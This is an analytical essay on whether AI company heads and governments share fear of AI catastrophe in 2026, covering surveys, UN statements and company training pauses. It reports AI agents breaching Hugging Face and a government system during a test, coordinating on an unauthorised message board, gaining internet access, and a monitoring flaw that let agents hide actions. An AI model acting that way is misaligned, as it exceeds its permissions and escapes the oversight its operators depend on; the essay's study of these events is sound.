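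All four wanted slower development, which is more than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked for when they signed the extinction statement in 2023. They agreed on much less beyond that. Of the three, only Altman matched a specific promise, saying OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He thought companies could start working on safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, whereas Amodei believed some of the most useful coordination would need government support. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed "working through".

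Musk then repeated his claim that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But he signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI the same year, so his agreement is a poor guide to what he will do. None of the endorsements defined "slow", so a company could call almost any pace slower than it might have been.

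Critics doubted the motives behind the appeal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic, Berkowitz reported on the day the essay came out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was an attempt to get rules written in their favour or an election-season trick. Sacks was hostile, but it was reasonable to ask the companies to show their sincerity by giving something up.

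### The comparison with October 1962

The comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis depends on how close disaster came, who felt the fear, whether rivals shared it, whether they could act at once, and how soon they reached agreements.

Disaster was much closer in 1962, when nuclear warheads were already in Cuba and Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Christiano's estimate of 4% for a whole year is less than 0.1% a week if the risk is spread evenly, and his later estimate of 10% is about 0.2% a week. These are all guesses, and Christiano does not expect the risk to stay constant, but the gap is very large. Amodei's catastrophe also required a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face. A similar breach of a hospital or power grid could have been far worse, as Booth notes, but some people could still have escaped it.

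The 2026 incidents are more worrying in one respect because they went unnoticed for so long. OpenAI did not know for about two months that its agents had been inside an Australian government system, whereas Kennedy knew he was in a crisis even though he did not know how many warheads were in Cuba.

In 1962 the two heads of government who feared catastrophe could stop the confrontation themselves, whereas in 2026 the fear was mostly among researchers and company heads. Alarm was broad within the industry, and in July 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. But Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said more cautiously that it must develop under human control, according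 to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Anthony Albanese of Australia, the head of government with the most direct experience of a breach, telephoned Altman to complain but had no power over how OpenAI trained its models.

The rival companies shared the experience to some extent, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, which Cohen's theory predicts companies will find hard. Amodei may be an exception, though he had worried about AI for years and had another reason for changing his mind.

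The rival governments did not share this moment of alarm. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was experiencing it. Siobhan Kennedy reports that the Chinese regard American executives' warnings of extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei and his company made that suspicion easy to hold by combining their warning with calls to keep the most advanced chips from China. Khrushchev could write to President Kennedy that he thought Kennedy also understood the danger, but in September 2026 no one in Beijing or Washington had comparable grounds for writing such a letter.

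Khrushchev could also order the missiles home, and did so within a week of Kennedy's television address. Company heads have some of this power, and OpenAI, for example, paused part of its training in August. But each controls only one company, and Amodei accepted that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Beyond that point, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Company heads could therefore act only partly on their fear. The American and Chinese presidents had more power to arrange a joint slowdown, but had given little sign of sharing that fear.

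The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents faster than the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline after the Cuban crisis. The White House announced the AI channel on 25 September, 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure, while the hotline took almost eight months. However, in 2026 the two governments only promised a channel, whereas the 1963 memorandum specified one, and neither agreement required any restraint. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit where the leaders made this promise produced no major breakthroughs. A treaty limiting what governments may do would have to come by late April 2027 to follow OpenAI's disclosure as quickly as the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed the Cuban crisis, so it is too early to say that AI has missed that mark.

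### Warning shot or engineering failure?

Many people called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger while it is still small. There is good evidence that some insiders took it as a warning. The breach helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown that he had considered pointless in 2023, and Christiano cited such incidents as a reason for his alarm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain one at this level. A warning can change minds without ending in disaster, as the Cuban crisis did.

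The sceptics see the breach as a more ordinary security failure. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames the panic on journalists and researchers who repeated an account that made the industry's products sound powerful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure. If they are right, the obvious remedy is better engineering and legal liability, and an official could take the breach very seriously without wanting to slow AI down.

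Poor containment explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. METR, which is outside the company, described agents coordinating for days on an unauthorised message board, and that is hard to explain by a missing restriction alone. But the sceptics have a strong point about where the information came from. The public first learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI, which had no legal duty to disclose it, and the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. Kennedy, by contrast, had photographs of the launch sites from his own air force. A president who learns of a danger from a company with products to sell and rules to influence has an easy reason to discount it.

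An incident between the United States and China would be harder to discount. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked Siobhan Kennedy what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website next, or the reverse. Each government would need to convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called this "really terrifying", because the two sides trust each other so little that neither would know whether it was facing a faulty model or a deliberate act. This resembles the fear of miscalculation that President Kennedy described to Khrushchev in October 1962, and both governments would feel it at the same time.

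## Do the people with power over AI share the same fear?

Someone who calls AI dangerous may mean that people will lose control of it, that criminals or hostile states will misuse it, or that a rival will get it first. Loss of control threatens every developer and government in much the same way. Fear of misuse can also unite rivals if they worry about the same culprits, such as terrorists seeking biological weapons, but it divides them if each suspects the other. Fear of a rival getting ahead is a reason to speed up. In 2026 researchers, company staff, company heads and governments weighed these fears very differently.

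### What researchers tell surveys

In the best-known survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, giving differently worded questions to random groups. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

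Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. Who chooses to answer also matters. When organisers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk, the median answer was between 40% and 60% before the speakers began.

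A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and let them reply in their own words. The team's article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which favours the organisation's own method, reports that only 4% of those invited to the UCL survey took part, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

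The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance of happening and still worry more about something more likely. But that researcher may never mention extinction to a minister, so answers to the open-ended question are probably the better guide to what researchers would press governments to do.

A newer survey defined catastrophe much more narrowly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It described two possible worlds. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

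| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

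The panel answered a month before the Hugging Face breach, so its views may have changed since. Even its figures for rapid progress are far below the 4% risk within a year that Paul Christiano estimated in September. But his estimate was for a permanent loss of control, which would not necessarily kill so many people so quickly.

Experts sound more alarmed when the bar for a catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths. The experts still put five risks above 10% if companies and governments took practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental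 harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Most of these could happen even if people stayed in control of AI.

Researchers agree more about the pace of development than about the danger. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of how far opinion moved.

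### The scientists who doubt it

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known scientist to reject the fear. He has argued for years that language models learn mainly from text and have no adequate model of the physical world, so making them larger will not produce superintelligence. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and engineers need not build it into a machine. He expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through years of design and correction.

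The first of these arguments is about timing, and the rapid progress of 2026 has made it harder to rely on. The Hugging Face breach counts against the second, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to do well on a test, without needing any wish to dominate. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is stronger, since engineers did learn from the breach. But it holds only as long as people can still correct the next design after each failure, which those who fear a permanent loss of control deny.

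Some people doubt the danger without having thought about it much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. This could be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or equally because people who find the worry implausible don't bother to study it.

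### The staff

Some people who build frontier AI give much higher odds of catastrophe than the typical researcher in these surveys. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Times of Israel. Scribner (2026) reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

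OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a possible next stage in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control.

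By late November, the fear extended to models that already existed. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

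This is better evidence of belief than a signature on an open letter, because these employees work with the models and their companies earn money by releasing them. But "many" could mean a small or a large share of the workforce, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The employees also disagreed about the remedy.

The July petition, which Dario Amodei also signed, proposed a policy that many of them could support. It called for the means to slow AI development in case the risks outran human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). That is easier to agree on than whether it is time to slow down.

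### The heads of the companies

Amodei fears both losing control of AI and losing the race to an authoritarian state. He wrote in September that building AI too fast was reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His fear of losing the race limits how far he would go in acting on his fear of losing control.

Sam Altman has also written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He expects progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because monitoring models and making a proper case for their safety take resources, which he thinks are worth spending. A few days before Amodei's essay, Altman's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that OpenAI would support international methods for deciding when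 development should slow or stop.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join them. On 15 September he wrote that each laboratory was responsible for going no faster than it could train its models safely, and already had incentives to do so, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). One incentive was legal liability for harm. The other was that people would not want agents that ignored their instructions, so companies would make their models more aligned to sell them. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without first asking competitors to do the same. Eleven days later, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he had made much the same case.

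Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

If Zuckerberg and Huang are right, there is no assurance game to solve, because each company does best by moving at a safe pace whatever its competitors do. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, since an assistant that deletes its owner's files will lose sales. But Hugging Face was the victim of a test, not a dissatisfied buyer, and a model could please its users while harming others. Liability is meant to cover such victims, but no company could pay for a catastrophe of the size Amodei describes, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit is far less than the damage it could cause.

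Zuckerberg's own example counts in his favour, because delaying a product is a bigger sacrifice than endorsing an essay. He is also less relaxed about the technology than his reputation suggests. He urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", the process that alarms Amodei. The two disagree mainly about whether companies need promises from each other.

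All of these men hold positions that suit their interests. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, and Anthropic might benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. Executives also have a legal reason for caution. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals soon made an argument like Zuckerberg's. An executive who fears AI might therefore, on legal advice, sound much like one who does not.

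### Governments at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Altman took their warning to the United Nations Security Council, at a meeting France convened. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both asked governments for safeguards and assurance that no single company or country would hold all the power. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing.

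Britain accepted the warning almost without reservation. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments that companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

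Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or creating a new system of global governance to restrain it. He offered to share the benefits of American technology with allies. He did not rule out that the danger is real. Donald Trump had been more dismissive ten days earlier, when reporters asked him about a slowdown. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of "things that won't happen", and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we could put guardrails", but did not describe any.

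The American position had not softened by mid-October, although the public was uneasy. In five national polls during 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). This case is hard to explain with a theory of elite fear, because the president seems less afraid than the voters.

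China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council about a different danger. He said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and criticised those who would form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and make others take sides. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models, as China has done.

Fu feared exclusion and dependence, and open models are a sensible answer to that fear, since nobody can cut a country off from a model it has already downloaded. They are a much less obvious answer to misuse or loss of control, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies. Supporters reply that openness lets more people find such flaws. Still, a government that mainly feared a model nobody could stop would probably say more about the risks of releasing one.

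Many other governments voiced alarm that week. Two days before the meeting, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such controls. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the governments most willing to express the fear had little direct authority over the developers.

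### What each rival knows about the other

Shared fear, in the sense defined at the start, exists to some extent among the companies. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all publicly endorsed slower development because of the danger, and each knows that the others have too. This doesn't establish that they trust each other to act on it. Zuckerberg's refusal to join them weakens the agreement, since a worried company may keep racing if it expects a confident one to.

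The American and Chinese governments do not share this fear in public. Xi Jinping's insistence on human control sounds like the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. But no government wants AI to escape human control, so a leader can insist on it even if he thinks the risk is tiny, and without indicating what he would give up to reduce it. Washington says it fears losing to China, and Beijing says it fears American dominance. If either government acts on its stated fear, it gives the other more reason to be afraid.

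Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to what they privately believe. An executive may exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules. A president may play it down because admitting it would oblige him to act, or because he expects to bargain and, as Jervis argued about the game of Chicken, the side that seems more afraid invites the other to exploit it. Khrushchev told the Presidium in private that he had been frightened over Cuba, but only a very small circle knew this at the time. Equivalent records for Trump and Xi, if they exist, are unlikely to be open for decades.

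The American government's actions give some evidence of what its officials fear. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Anthropic had to take them offline, and Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards, according to Scribner. An administration that saw no danger in advanced AI would probably not have done this to a leading American company. But the order does not show that officials fear losing control of AI. Because it singles out foreigners, it suggests that they were worried about who would use the models, and they could have that worry while still wanting America to build better ones.

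Even if Trump and Xi both privately feared losing control of AI, that would not be enough to produce restraint. In the worked example, two rivals who both feared catastrophe still raced because each thought the other was unafraid. Each leader would need some reason to believe the other was afraid, and the calls for pacing have not given them one. China called the American companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic" within two days of Amodei's essay, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. At the Security Council, representatives of both governments heard the same warning, and each then heard the other talk mainly about something else.

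## Have AI companies acted on the fear they express?

An AI company that fears what it is building can slow down without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act, so its conduct is better evidence of its beliefs than a speech at the United Nations. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the company gave up and whether a company without the fear would have done the same. The second is harder to judge, because AI companies have commercial and legal reasons to be careful whatever their executives think about human extinction.

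### Promises the companies could rewrite

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to let outside experts test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. None of these commitments would have stopped a project, so the companies gave up very little by signing.

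Companies made stricter promises in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below it. But each company would set its own level and judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

The details went into the companies' safety frameworks, some of which predated the Seoul summit. In September 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It sometimes acted on this policy at some disadvantage to itself, as in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A month earlier, OpenAI had loosened its framework, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk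 system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

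A worried player in an assurance game reasons the same way when it expects the others to race, so Anthropic may have been just as afraid as before. But a promise to stop is most useful when competitors are not stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because they weren't. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the race itself. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports his argument that they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their promises into law.

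OpenAI still had its equivalent clause when a model triggered it. As Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had committed to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have done so. It paused part of its work and said it would rewrite the framework.

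OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, less than five weeks after the finding. It had added safeguards in the meantime, and they may have been good enough. But OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it made the launch decision itself under rules it was rewriting. The federal government's review of new models was voluntary.

### Four slowdowns

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed in public about who should control the pace of AI development. OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments should set the rules. A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, and promised to help build the means to do so, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the Hugging Face breach in July, each company announced two slowdowns. Some affected pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from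 enormous amounts of text, and others affected reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Announced in 2026 | What slowed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold | Time to improve monitoring, alignment and security |
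| 1 September, Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Time to add live monitoring and secure its test environments |
| 26 September, OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

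The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. Smaller training runs continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. OpenAI can afford the monitoring at that level of spending, and the lost research time may have hurt the company more.

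A company that didn't fear catastrophe would probably have done much of this anyway. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second breach could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep employees who were afraid, which would have mattered even to executives who weren't. Several senior safety employees had left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

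Anthropic's first slowdown is harder to explain as publicity. On 14 August the company said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had suspended some reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The suspension therefore probably began before the 14 August statement. The statement was compatible with the suspension because only part of the training had stopped, but a company that wanted to advertise its caution would have had good reason to mention it.

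*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the engineers had to meet security criteria before they could return. The reassignment began three months before the July incidents, so public embarrassment over them cannot explain it. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the reassignment is only moderate evidence of fear.

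OpenAI's September pause was broader than its first. It lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The events before the pause exposed a weakness in OpenAI's August promises, which required staff to stop a run if they could not dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. In *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a Beijing News article on who is calling for a slowdown, Luo (2026) reports that the new monitoring caught the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, but that the team was confused about whether to pause and took two and a half hours to shut the run down by hand.

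Luo also reports Altman's statement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it still had a lot of safety work to do. If that was the real reason, this may have been a larger sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money. But the company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and a listing would have exposed its finances to closer scrutiny. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* had already called the August pause a cover for disappointing finances. The commenter offered no evidence, though an outsider would find it hard to prove or disprove the claim.

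Some of the delays had nothing to do with safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing capacity. The product's popularity caused the shortage, so this does not count as restraint.

### What six weeks buys

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the most interesting of the four because the company says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it trained the next generation. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic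 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and its shares had been trading for only eleven days when it announced the delay. They rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but it would more likely have fallen if shareholders had thought the delay would be expensive.

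Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic would have done without the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, accepts that Anthropic's postponement of one large training run is a real delay but thinks it achieves very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses his group's model to estimate that the postponement pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods to use in the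 next run.

Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The company let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working twice as fast as the year before could stop completely for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress over the year.

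Lifland has a higher opinion of another step. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This slows recursive self-improvement directly, because each generation of AI has to wait before helping to build the next. In Lifland's model, keeping to this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay Anthropic's full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

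The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants governments to require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees.
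4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Government could block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei wants everyone to wait at least 60 days but has committed Anthropic to only 14 on its own. The difference roughly measures how much the company's restraint depends on its rivals, as in an assurance game. But a company that only wanted to look responsible might also choose 14 days, because it would get credit for waiting even if no one else did anything.

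Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is at most about a year, so he thinks no purely American slowdown could last long enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

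### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as Amodei promised in September. This access costs little but lets outsiders publish unwelcome facts. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed was one example, since it appeared only weeks before Amodei's second call to slow down.

OpenAI took a similar risk. In a pilot review, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg. Evaluators can make a company's promises easier to check but cannot enforce them, and the company can withdraw their access because the arrangement is voluntary.

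### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. But they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the opening of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

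*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. So the proposal has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up. Altman and Brockman did cite the September pause as a sacrifice OpenAI had made "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

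They did suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The score is easy to compute, which would help with verification. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most dangerous improvements.

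### Money and politics

The companies' spending suggests they expect the race to continue. OpenAI's infrastructure commitments make sense only if it keeps building and selling more powerful models. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may be less patient with delays when the share price is falling.

Amodei defends competing at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that adopts responsible practices attracts good staff, and that its competitors copy the practices to keep up. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts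 that the company sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with the example of someone who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if their own company builds it, but only 60% if a competitor does. By that person's estimates, stopping alone would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on each company's opinion of itself, and if every company thinks it is the safe one, they can all race for the same reason.

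The companies differ more clearly in their political spending. In August 2025 Brockman was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier developers. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but the donation fits poorly with his call fifteen months later for binding limits on superintelligence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards, and the same month it dropped its own promise to pause. Both decisions fit Kaplan's view that rules should apply to everyone.

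### Advertising, or rules to shut out rivals?

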